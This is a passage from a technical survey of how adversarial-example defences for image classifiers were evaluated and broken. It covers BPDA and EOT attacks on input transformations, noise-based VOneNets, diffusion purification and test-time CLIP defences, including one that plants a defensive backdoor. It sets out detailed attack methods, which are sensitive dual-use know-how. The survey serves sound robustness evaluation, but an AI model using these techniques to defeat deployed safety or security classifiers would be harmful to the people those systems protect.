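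The forward pass has to include the real rounding. An attacker who left it out might stop at (0.49, 0.255), where the unrounded score is −0.01. The defence rounds this point to (0.5, 0.3), which the classifier labels correctly. In a deep network, the forward pass also determines where the attacker takes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues tried using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes against two CIFAR-10 defences. This attack was many times less effective than BPDA on one and completely ineffective on the other.

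The identity can stand in for rounding to 3 bits because both have an average slope of 1, even though the slope of rounding is zero everywhere except at the thresholds. Rounding to 3 bits leaves eight brightness levels, each a seventh of the range apart, so most pixel values stay the same after rounding if every value changes by 0.005. But if the values are spread evenly, about 3.5% of them are close enough to a threshold to cross it, and each of those jumps by 0.143. The average change after rounding is therefore 0.035 × 0.143 = 0.005, the same as before. The average slope is the one that matters here because over 5,000 values cross a threshold in a 224 × 224 image.

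The identity is a poor stand-in for a transformation whose output doesn't line up with the input pixel by pixel. Cropping and enlarging an image moves its contents, so the identity would assign gradients to the wrong pixels. These operations are differentiable, so the attacker can use their real derivatives instead. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden jump from 0 to 1 in thermometer encoding with a ramp.

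BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its approximate gradient makes each step slightly inaccurate. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the search needed to converge.

### Averaging over random transformations

EOT comes from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) sought adversarial examples that survive changes in viewpoint and lighting. They 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They also altered 1,000 ImageNet images and put each through 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time.

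The same method works when the defender supplies the randomness. If r stands for the random values that the defence draws, the attacker looks for the change that raises the average loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_r\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(g(x+\delta;r)),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

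$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_r[\ell]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\delta\,\ell\bigl(f(g(x+\delta;r_i)),y\bigr)$$

The attacker makes new draws at every step, because a search that reused the same k draws might find a change that works only for those draws.

The number of draws needed depends on how noisy the gradients are, and hardly at all on how many transformations the defence can choose from. Suppose the noise in a single gradient is three times as long as the true average gradient and points in a random direction. The gradient from one draw then has a cosine similarity of 0.32 to the true average. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 0.73, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.96. Carlini and colleagues also note that an enormous number of possible random values need not make a defence much harder to attack.

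For a defence that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the two techniques. A version for an L2 budget looks like this:

```
δ ← 0
for each step of the attack:
    G ← 0
    repeat k times:
        draw new random values r
        z ← g(x + δ, r)                  (the real transformation)
        h ← gradient of the loss at z    (through the classifier only)
        G ← G + h / k                    (identity stand-in)
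    δ ← δ + η · G / length(G)
    if length(δ) > ε, shrink δ to length ε
    clip x + δ to the range 0–1
run x + δ through new draws and record the share of correct answers
```

With k = 1 and no random values, this attack is plain BPDA. If the transformation is differentiable, the attacker passes h back through its real derivative, which gives plain EOT.

Carlini and colleagues suggest gradually restoring the randomness once the attack works on one fixed draw, and checking that the success rate starts to fall. The tester can also double k until robust accuracy stops dropping.

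EOT finds the change that works best across the draws, but there may be no change within the budget that works on most of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change. Random transformations could therefore add some real robustness at a small L2 budget, and a failed attack that used many draws is better evidence of this than one that used a single draw.

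### Scoring a model that changes its answers

After an attack on a randomised model, each altered image has a probability p of a correct answer. Robust accuracy is the average of these probabilities under the worst change for each image:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\Pr_r\bigl[f(g(x_i+\delta;r))=y_i\bigr]$$

The minimum is outside the probability because the attacker has to choose the change before the model makes its draw.

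The tester estimates p by running the finished image through the model several times, and these runs need new random draws. Attack code often stops at the first error, which is fine for a deterministic model but can badly understate the robustness of a randomised one. Suppose a model is right on 90% of draws whatever the attacker does. An attack that checks the answer once at each of 100 steps will almost certainly find an error, because the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is about 0.003%. Without new draws, the test would report a robust accuracy near zero when the true figure is 90%, so the measured value would no longer be an upper bound on robust accuracy.

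Under Athalye and colleagues' strictest rule, an attack succeeds only if the model gets the altered image wrong in all ten runs. An altered image that the model still gets right 5% of the time has a 60% chance of meeting this standard, and one that it gets right 20% of the time has only an 11% chance. The rule favours the defender, so a score of 0% under it is strong evidence that a defence has failed. The rule is a poor way to demonstrate robustness, however, because a model that is right on only 20% of draws for every altered image would score about 89%.

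Some systems let an attacker submit the same image repeatedly, and a single error may then be enough for the attack to succeed. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a randomised defence classifies the image correctly with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that it is correct on all $N$ tries is $p^N$. At $p = 0.9$, this falls to 35% after ten tries.

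If the system combines several draws into one answer, the tester should score the combined answer. Suppose the system takes a majority vote over 11 draws and all the wrong answers agree on one label. If each draw has probability p of being classified correctly, the vote is correct 92% of the time for an image with p = 0.7 and 8% of the time for one with p = 0.3. Voting therefore raises accuracy on images that most draws classify correctly and lowers it on images that most draws get wrong.

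### Five transformations under L2 attack

Guo and colleagues provide the main ImageNet case with an L2 budget. They tested five transformations:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops, enlarges each to full size and averages the predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to 3 bits.
- JPEG compression saves the image at quality 75 out of 100 and reloads it.
- Total variance minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest.
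- Image quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of other photographs.

Total variance minimisation looks for a simple image z that matches x on the pixels it has kept:

$$\min_z\;\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here M is 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a discarded one, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03. Small adversarial changes add fine variation, which the TV term penalises, so rebuilding the image tends to remove them.

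Quilting uses a database of a million 5 × 5 patches from ImageNet training photographs. For each part of the image, it finds the patches with the closest pixel values, picks either the nearest one or a random one of the ten nearest, and hides the seams. The result consists entirely of clean patches, but the attacker's pixels still determine which patches the defence picks, so a small change to the input can produce a different picture.

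Guo and colleagues ran four standard attacks, none of which took the transformation into account. In their "grey-box" tests, the attacker knew the network's weights but was unaware of the transformation. In their "black-box" tests, they took adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on networks trained on transformed images. Quilting stopped 80–90% of these attacks, even at relative L2 lengths approaching 0.08. When the attacker had the weights of the networks trained on transformed images, the better defences still classified up to half of the adversarial images correctly.

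They also compared three transformations with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on one-step adversarial examples generated using several models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations with an average relative length of 0.06.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
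| One gradient step | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Ten gradient steps | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

The transformations look far better than adversarial training against every attack that takes more than one step, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the transformations. The attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained model but didn't know about their defences.

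"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" does consider informed attackers. It calls median filtering a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it, and concludes that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and random. Total variance minimisation and quilting are both, so the paper predicts that they will be the strongest defences. This was a reasonable prediction in 2017, but the paper leaves attacks designed to get round the transformations to future work.

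Athalye and colleagues built those attacks. They started from the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, a relative length of 0.01, which is probably a raw length of about 1.9 (the published units conflict). At that size, the best variants had kept over 60% accuracy under the original attacks, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced this on Inception v3. They then chose a method for each transformation:

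| Transformation | Obstacle for the attacker | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Randomness | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | No useful gradient | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | No useful gradient | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variance minimisation | Both | BPDA and EOT |
| Image quilting | Both | BPDA and EOT |

Accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%, and every adversarial image was classified as its randomly chosen target class. The transformations almost certainly gave no useful protection at this budget.

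The result covers each transformation separately, applied before an ordinary classifier. Guo and colleagues also combined cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting, but Athalye and colleagues didn't report a separate attack on that combination. They cited earlier work showing that an ensemble of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. The combination would therefore probably fail too, but a direct attack would have been better evidence.

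*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested the cropping defence and two other randomised defences, and found that BPDA and EOT defeated all three, although adding more randomness made it harder for the attacks to produce high-confidence errors.

### Three L∞ cases

The other well-known ImageNet cases used L∞ budgets in the attacks that broke them, so their numbers aren't comparable with the L2 result.

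Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they tested attackers who knew about the defence. Their strongest attacker tried to fool the network under 21 fixed patterns at once, on 500 images that the network had classified correctly. The lowest accuracy for Inception v3 was 32.8%, under a one-step attack with an L∞ budget of 10/255.

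EOT samples the patterns, so it doesn't need the attack on all of them that Xie and colleagues dismissed as "computationally impossible". With 30 random patterns per step, a 100-step attack computes 3,000 gradients, compared with 1.25 million if it used every pattern at every step. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule. Their L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, was smaller than the one used to obtain the 32.8%.

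*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) introduces a defence that replaces 100 randomly chosen pixels, mostly in the background, with random neighbours, then smooths the image with a wavelet filter. On images that ResNet-50 originally classified correctly, a majority vote over ten runs gave accuracies from 81.5% under a one-step attack to 98.0% under Carlini–Wagner. All of these attacks were generated without taking the defence into account. Prakash and colleagues left out PGD because they thought it did not scale well to large images.

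Athalye and Carlini used BPDA for the pixel replacement and reduced accuracy to 0% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Replacing 100 pixels changes about 0.1% of the image, so the replacement step is very close to the identity function. In 97% of cases, their targeted attack produced the chosen label in at least nine out of ten runs.

The third defence, the High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser, is a denoising network that its designers tested only against attacks that did not take it into account. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) noticed that ordinary denoisers leave traces of the adversarial change that grow through the classifier's layers, so they trained theirs to make the classifier's outputs on the denoised image match its outputs on the clean one. With Inception v3, the defended model scored 76.2%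 on clean images, 75.2% at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255. Under Athalye and Carlini's attack at 4/255, it scored 0%.

Athalye and Carlini describe 4/255 as a stricter limit than those in either original paper. For the denoiser, it equals the lower of the two budgets that Liao and colleagues tested. For Pixel Deflection, whether 4/255 is stricter depends on the units. Prakash and colleagues' main tests used normalised L2 sizes of 0.02 to 0.05, which they describe as RMS changes. An L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an RMS change of at most 0.016, below that range. But Prakash and colleagues also compare their figures directly with Guo and colleagues' relative lengths. If their figures are relative lengths too, 4/255 can reach about 0.03 on a typical photograph, which is within the range tested. Either way, a fall to 0% accuracy at such a small budget contradicts any claim of white-box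 robustness.

### What caused each fall

The denoiser is the simplest case because it is differentiable and has no randomness, so an attacker who knew about it needed only ordinary PGD. The original score was high only because the attacks had ignored the denoiser.

Guo and colleagues' transformations and Pixel Deflection had the same problem, but telling the attacker about them wouldn't have been enough to fix it, because ordinary PGD gets no useful gradient through rounding or JPEG compression. A tester who added these steps to the model and ran PGD would probably have seen high accuracy again and mistaken it for robustness.

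The attackers in Xie and colleagues' tests knew about the defence and had usable gradients, so these results show most clearly the effect of optimising against too few random draws. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns it had optimised against, but accuracy was 62.9% on new patterns because the attack had overfitted to those 21. The one-step attack transferred well, with accuracy of 30.4% on the fixed patterns and 32.8% on new ones, but it was too crude to find most of the errors that EOT later found.

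DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner made the overfitting worse because they are minimum-norm attacks, which stop close to the decision boundary. Xie and colleagues tested a version of their defence with only four patterns, which differed by a one-pixel shift. After attacks on three of the patterns, accuracy on the fourth was still 70.2% under Carlini–Wagner and 97.2% under DeepFool. They took this as evidence for the defence, but it supports at least as strongly the conclusion that the adversarial images had barely crossed the decision boundary. The same effect may explain why Pixel Deflection scored higher against Carlini–Wagner than against a single gradient step.

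A tester can separate these causes by running four tests at the same budget:

1. Attack the classifier without the transformation, then score the altered images on the defended model.
2. Attack the defended model with BPDA and one fixed draw, and score the images on that draw.
3. Score the images from the second test on new draws.
4. Attack with BPDA and EOT, and score on new draws.

If accuracy falls sharply between the first two tests, the defence was relying on an uninformed attacker. Repeating the second test without BPDA shows how much the missing gradient matters. If accuracy rises from the second test to the third, the attack has overfitted to its random draw. The fourth test shows how much of that apparent robustness EOT can remove.

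### The defenders' replies

Guo and colleagues gave the most interesting argument for secret randomness. An attacker who doesn't know the draw has to find one change that works for the whole distribution of transformed images, which is harder than fooling a single image. This is true, and it agrees with the finding that wider transformations call for larger changes. But changes with a relative length of 0.01 were still enough to defeat their five transformations on every image.

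Lucas and colleagues tested whether randomness was responsible for the robustness of three CIFAR-10 defences. They made each one deterministic by reusing the same random seed, then attacked both versions. A defence that votes over noisy copies of the image was about equally robust either way once it used five copies. The two versions of an energy-based purifier, which cleans up the image after adding noise, were also almost equally robust. However, a purifier based on a diffusion model scored 67% with a fixed seed and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between just two noise patterns gave 83%. The 21-point difference may be a real gain in robustness, or the attack may have been poorly suited to random noise.

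Randomness does help against some weaker attackers. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested eight ImageNet models, including two randomised ones, one of which used random resizing and padding. These two usually kept higher accuracy than the others under black-box attacks that rely on repeated queries, because random outputs make it hard for the attacker to tell which changes to the image are working. In white-box tests with gradients adapted to each defence, an adversarially trained model did best. A company that exposes only its model's outputs might reasonably want the protection randomness gives, but it can't use these black-box results to claim white-box robustness.

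Liao and colleagues argued that white-box attacks are rare in practice and that defences against black-box attacks matter more. Athalye and Carlini replied that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too. However, their tests were all white-box, so neither side settled the question for these defences.

After seeing the attack on their defence, Guo and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that the defence might be stronger if the attacker didn't know the exact quilting process. Keeping the algorithm secret wouldn't satisfy Kerckhoffs' principle. It would be better to keep the patch database secret, because the defender could replace it after a leak. But an attacker could build several databases from public photographs and average over them with EOT, so a convincing case for a secret database would need to include a test of that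 attack.

The attacks that broke these ImageNet defences date from 2018, but research on transforming the input continued. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) acknowledges that attacks which average over the randomness easily break most random defences, and proposes looking for preprocessing that withstands them. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines image compression as a defence. The same ideas have spread to text. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), an adaptive attack reduced most deterministic defences to nearly 0%, but defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the text still scored over 60%, which the paper treats as a very loose upper bound.

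## Testing defences that purify images, add internal noise or adjust at test time

BPDA and EOT were enough to break the best-known input transformations of 2017 and 2018. Three later kinds of defence are harder to test: those that add noise inside the network, those that rebuild the image in many random steps, and those that run a short optimisation on each image before classifying it. The attacker can often compute an exact gradient in principle, but this takes so much memory or time that testers have used approximations instead. The results for internal noise include L2 tests on ImageNet, but most figures for the other two kinds come from L∞ tests or from CIFAR-10.

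### Noise modelled on the visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, compared 30 ImageNet networks with recordings from V1, the first area of the visual cortex, in macaque monkeys. The better a network's responses predicted those of the neurons, the better it resisted weak attacks (the correlation was 0.85). They then built VOneNets, in which a fixed model of V1 replaces a network's first layers. The model has three stages:

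1. A bank of 512 Gabor filters, each a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, picks out edges and textures of particular angles and widths. The filter settings follow published measurements of monkey neurons, and training doesn't change them.
2. Half the filters act as simple cells, which set negative responses to zero. The other half act as complex cells, which combine two responses a quarter of a cycle apart, $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$, and so react to a stripe wherever exactly it lies.
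3. Each unit's output z then becomes $z+\sqrt{z}\,\xi$, where ξ is a new draw from a standard bell curve. The spike counts of real neurons vary in much the same way, with a variance about equal to their mean.

Dapello and colleagues scaled the average response to 0.324, the mean number of spikes in 25 milliseconds, so a typical unit's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. The network can still classify images because the later layers pool about 1.6 million of these units. The noise stays on during training and testing.

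For the L2 tests, Dapello and colleagues used budgets of 0.15 and 0.6 on 5,000 validation images. At 224 × 224, these allow RMS changes of 0.1/255 and 0.4/255, which are so small that saving the image to an ordinary file can erase the attack. A budget of 0.6 still reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy almost to chance. The version with the V1 model kept over 44% accuracy.

The random noise also makes each gradient noisy, which could have weakened the attack. Dapello and colleagues therefore averaged ten gradients at each of 64 PGD steps and compared the results with those from using one gradient per step. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-50-based VOneNet, which scores 71.7% on clean images. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values.

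| Budget | One draw per step | Ten draws per step |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.15 | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| L2, 0.6 | 45.3% | 44.3% |
| L∞, 1/1020 | 63.4% | 61.9% |
| L∞, 1/255 | 36.4% | 30.3% |
| L1, 40 | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| L1, 160 | 42.2% | 40.4% |

Averaging barely changes accuracy at the L2 budgets, but it lowers accuracy by six points at the larger L∞ budget. A further search at that budget, on 500 images, used 128 draws per step and a better step size, which lowered accuracy from about 29% to 26%. Running 1,000 steps lowered it by another half a point, and random restarts didn't lower it further. The search seems to have converged, at least for this type of attack.

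A more direct check is to switch off the noise during both the attack and the scoring. This makes the gradients exact, yet the network kept more than half of its gain over the ordinary ResNet-50, so noisy gradients can't explain most of the gain. A network trained without noise did much worse, losing 30.6 points of average accuracy across the six attacks. The noise therefore seems to work mainly by making the later layers learn more robust features. The importance of the noise also weakens the biological explanation, because the versions with and without it predict the monkeys' neurons about equally well.

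The claim is sound but applies only to very small budgets. A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples with an L∞ limit of 4/255 averaged 52.3% accuracy over the same six attacks, compared with the VOneNet's 51.1%, but its clean accuracy was only 62.4%. At these budgets, the VOneNet offers similar robustness and better clean accuracy without the heavy computation of adversarial training. At an L2 budget of 2.4, however, the VOneNet's accuracy is close to chance, whereas the better of Singh and colleagues' two adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T models had 40.2% accuracy at a budget of 2.

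Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, studied how the noise helps. When they measured accuracy, they averaged gradients over eight noise draws per step and found that more draws made no significant difference. They did not average gradients in some other experiments, but this does not affect the robustness results because those experiments measured the geometry of the network's internal responses.

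Their explanation fits strong robustness at small budgets and none at larger ones. Repeated noisy responses to one image form a cloud, and a small adversarial change moves the cloud so little that the old and new clouds overlap. In L∞ tests, a linear classifier separated the two clouds less accurately as the budget shrank. More noise hides larger changes, but it also makes the clouds of different classes overlap, which lowers clean accuracy.

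### A retest in which AutoAttack was the weaker attack

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, objected that the V1 model had compared well with adversarial training only because the attacks were so weak. The original comparison's smaller L∞ budget, 1/1020, is a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. They retested the V1 model on CIFAR-10 with a small three-layer network and an L∞ budget of 8/255, again averaging ten gradients per step. They also tried replacing the V1 filters with a wavelet transform, a standard way of splitting an image into patterns of different sizes.

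| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, ten draws per step | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with noise | 50.8% | 24.0% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The V1 model's 9.5% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. This is compatible with the ImageNet results at L2 budgets of 0.15 and 0.6, because the budget, dataset and network all differ. It also confirms that the protection fades quickly as the budget grows.

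The last two columns, which matter more to a tester, show that AutoAttack is stronger than PGD on both models without noise and much weaker on both models with it, even though Su and Kempe used its version for randomised models, which also averages gradients. A tester who relied on AutoAttack alone would have ranked the V1 model above adversarial training. One likely reason for AutoAttack's weakness on noisy models is that APGD, unlike plain PGD, adjusts its search by comparing losses between steps. With a noisy model, a high loss can come from a chance draw of the noise, so the search may keep a poor image or shrink its steps too early.

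### Purifying an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a defence called DiffPure. It first blends the incoming image x with random noise ξ:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\xi$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, most of which also add a little new noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The setting t* controls how much noise is blended in, from 0 (none) to 1 (almost pure noise). On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues used 0.15. With the standard noise schedule, this multiplies the image by 0.89 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.23 on the 0–1 pixel scale. For a 224 × 224 image, the noise has an L2 norm of about 89, roughly thirty times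 an attacker's budget of 3.

The noise is meant to drown out the adversarial change while leaving the overall shapes to guide the reconstruction. Too little noise leaves some of the adversarial change in place, while too much also removes the object, and the model may then generate a different one. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images steadily closer to that of clean images. The proof doesn't show that the classifier will get any particular image right, so the evidence for DiffPure's robustness has to come from testing it against attacks.

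The DiffPure paper's strongest argument for purification is that it needs no training against a particular norm. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 1, the paper reports 70.9% accuracy for DiffPure, compared with 47.8% for a model trained on L2 adversarial examples and 19.2% for one trained on L∞ examples. On ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 scored 40.9% under AutoAttack, three points above the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison. Each DiffPure score comes from 512 images, so the ImageNet score has a sampling error of about two points.

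### Why the gradient is so expensive

Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate values of every layer during the forward pass and uses them in the backward pass to compute the gradient. A purifier with 150 denoising steps runs a large network 150 times, so backpropagating through it needs about 150 times the memory of one run. Earlier testers often avoided this by using BPDA or attacks without gradients.

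Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing. It starts from the purified image and solves a second equation that retraces the denoising path, computing the gradient along the way. The gradient would be exact if the retraced path matched the original, but a computer takes finite steps, so the two paths can differ. Suppose one forward step replaces x by x + 0.1x². Starting from 1, it gives 1.1. Reversing the step from 1.1 gives 1.1 − 0.1 × 1.21 = 0.979, which is 0.021 short of the starting point. Over many steps such errors can add up, and the attacker then computes the gradient at points the image never passed through.

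Gradient checkpointing and surrogate processes are better options. Gradient checkpointing stores only the image between denoising steps and recomputes each step's intermediate values when the backward pass reaches it. This gives an exact gradient and keeps memory use close to that of a single step, but it requires roughly one extra forward run per step. The surrogate process that Lee and Kim (2023) propose in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can backpropagate through all of them directly. The gradient is only approximate, but the attacker still scores the final images on the real defence.

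Either way, the attack takes a lot of computation, because the defence is random and the attacker must also average gradients over several draws. Lee and Kim ran 200 PGD steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 gradients per image. Through 150 denoising steps, that would take 1.2 million forward and backward passes of the denoising network per image, over 100 times AutoAttack's maximum on an ordinary model. A five-step surrogate would reduce this to 40,000.

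### What better gradients did to the scores

Lee and Kim retested DiffPure and four other defences on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Like DiffPure, GDMP and ADP are purifiers based on diffusion or a closely related kind of model. DISCO and SODEF correct the image or its internal features by other methods. The middle column gives accuracy under the kind of attack earlier tests relied on, and the last column gives accuracy under attacks that backpropagate through the defence or its surrogate.

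| Defence | With the earlier gradient | With direct backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% (adjoint) | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% (BPDA) | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% (BPDA) | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% (BPDA) | 0.0% |
| SODEF | 57.8% (adjoint) | 49.3% |

The defences were the same in both columns, so the gaps of 8 to 52 points measure only how poor the earlier gradients were. SODEF did worse than no defence, since the classifier it was protecting scored 53.7% on its own.

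BPDA was the weakest attack tested against DiffPure, leaving 81.5% accuracy, although it had worked very well against JPEG compression and rounding. A purifier removes most small changes and keeps those that look like part of a picture, so an attack that replaces it with the identity function when computing gradients probably makes changes that never reach the classifier.

Accuracy also depended on the attack. With the surrogate gradient, DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD with averaging (EOT). As in the V1 retest, AutoAttack was the weaker attack on a random model. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion purifiers, using the exact gradient if there is enough memory and the surrogate otherwise.

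Their result also changes how to read an experiment by Nie and colleagues. In the original tests, DiffPure scored 70.6% under AutoAttack, while a version that denoised without randomness scored 39.9%, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Nie and colleagues took this gap of about 31 points as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. Under the better attack, the random version falls to 46.8%, only about seven points above the deterministic version's original score. Most of the apparent benefit of randomness therefore probably came from a weakness in the original attack. The deterministic version might also score lower under a better attack, so the real benefit is uncertain.

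Stronger attacks made less difference at a small L2 budget. With ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues had reported 78.6% accuracy for DiffPure, and Lee and Kim's stronger attack left it at 79.5%, so the better gradient found essentially no new errors. ADP fell from 79.6% under AutoAttack to 73.3% under PGD with averaging. One reason may be the size of the budget. The L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, about three and a half times 0.5, so a better search has much more room to find errors.

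The same may not hold for ImageNet, where a budget of 3 allows a similar average change per value but across 49 times as many values. The 40.9% that Nie and colleagues report for ImageNet also relies on adjoint gradients and AutoAttack, the two choices that proved weak on CIFAR-10. That figure is best read as a loose upper bound and offers little support for the claim that DiffPure beats adversarial training. *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack made for diffusion purifiers, is a good starting point for a direct test because it covers L2 and L∞ budgets on both datasets.

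Even Lee and Kim's figures may be too high. *ADBM* (2024) describes earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure as insufficient, and uses exact gradients from checkpointing with many steps and noise draws.

### Defences that adjust to each image

Test-time defences do some of their processing when an image arrives. Much recent research on them concerns CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns an image and a phrase into two vectors and measures how closely their directions match. To classify an ImageNet photograph, it compares the image with 1,000 phrases such as "a photo of a husky" and picks the best match. Retraining CLIP on adversarial examples takes a lot of data and often lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, so correcting each image at test time is an attractive alternative.

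In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these defences on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 1/255 and ten PGD steps. The attack reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 0%. Accuracy under attack was 51.0% with R-TPT, which tunes the phrases for each image and combines predictions from several altered views of it. It was 27.8% with TTC, which tries to counter the attack by pushing the image away from its current position, and 10.2% with ET3, which adjusts the image to lower a measure of how unusual it looks to CLIP. At a budget of 4/255, a 50-step attack reduced accuracy to 0.3% with TTC and 0.9% with ET3.

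Wang and colleagues' own defence, BaP, kept 39.6% at 1/255. It uses a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond in a chosen way to a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here the defender plants one as an alarm. The defender first makes 1,000 adversarial examples and measures the average shift they cause in the activations of one layer. From this shift, BaP keeps the directions that clean images hardly use and combines them into a trigger direction t. It then picks an output direction y that clean images also hardly use, and changes the layer's weights W:

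$$W'=W+\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|_2^2}$$

An activation along the trigger t now produces an extra output along y. Wang and colleagues set the length of t to 5 and that of y to 40, so the edit turns a component of 0.1 along t into an extra output of 0.8. If the total response p(x) along y reaches 1.93, BaP flags the image as suspicious.

It then alters the suspicious image in three gradient steps, by up to 4/255 per pixel value. The first two steps move CLIP's internal description of the image away from where it was, and the third moves it towards the region typical of clean images. Without the first two steps, average robust accuracy over 16 datasets was 22.3%, compared with 52.3% for the full defence.

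### Weighing two goals in one attack

An attacker who knows about BaP wants CLIP to get the image wrong and the alarm to stay silent. Wang and colleagues put both goals into one loss, which their adaptive attack tries to raise:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}(x)-\beta\,\max\bigl(p(x)-1.93,\;0\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second, weighted by β, penalises setting off the alarm. The table gives ImageNet accuracy at an L∞ budget of 1/255, again with ten steps.

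| Weight β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with BaP | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |
| CLIP alone | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Raising β from 0 to 0.1 made the attack much stronger, but raising it to 1 undid more than half of that gain. This is because PGD has a fixed step size, so moving further along one term's gradient leaves less movement along the other's. Suppose that in an L2 attack the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has length 1, the gradient of the alarm response has length 4, and the two are at right angles. With β = 0.1, about 93% of each step's length goes towards a wrong answer and 37% towards lowering the alarm response. With β = 1, the figures are 24% and 97%, so each of the attack's ten steps makes only about a quarter of the possible progress towards an error.

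The penalty also disappears once the response drops below the threshold. The next step then follows the cross-entropy loss alone and may push the response above the threshold again, so a heavy penalty can make the search go back and forth across it. In an L∞ attack, which follows only the signs of the combined gradient, a large β can reverse the direction for many values.

The second row of the table supports this explanation. CLIP alone has no alarm for the attack to silence, yet its accuracy also rises with β, so the heavier weight must have made the attack worse at causing errors. Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

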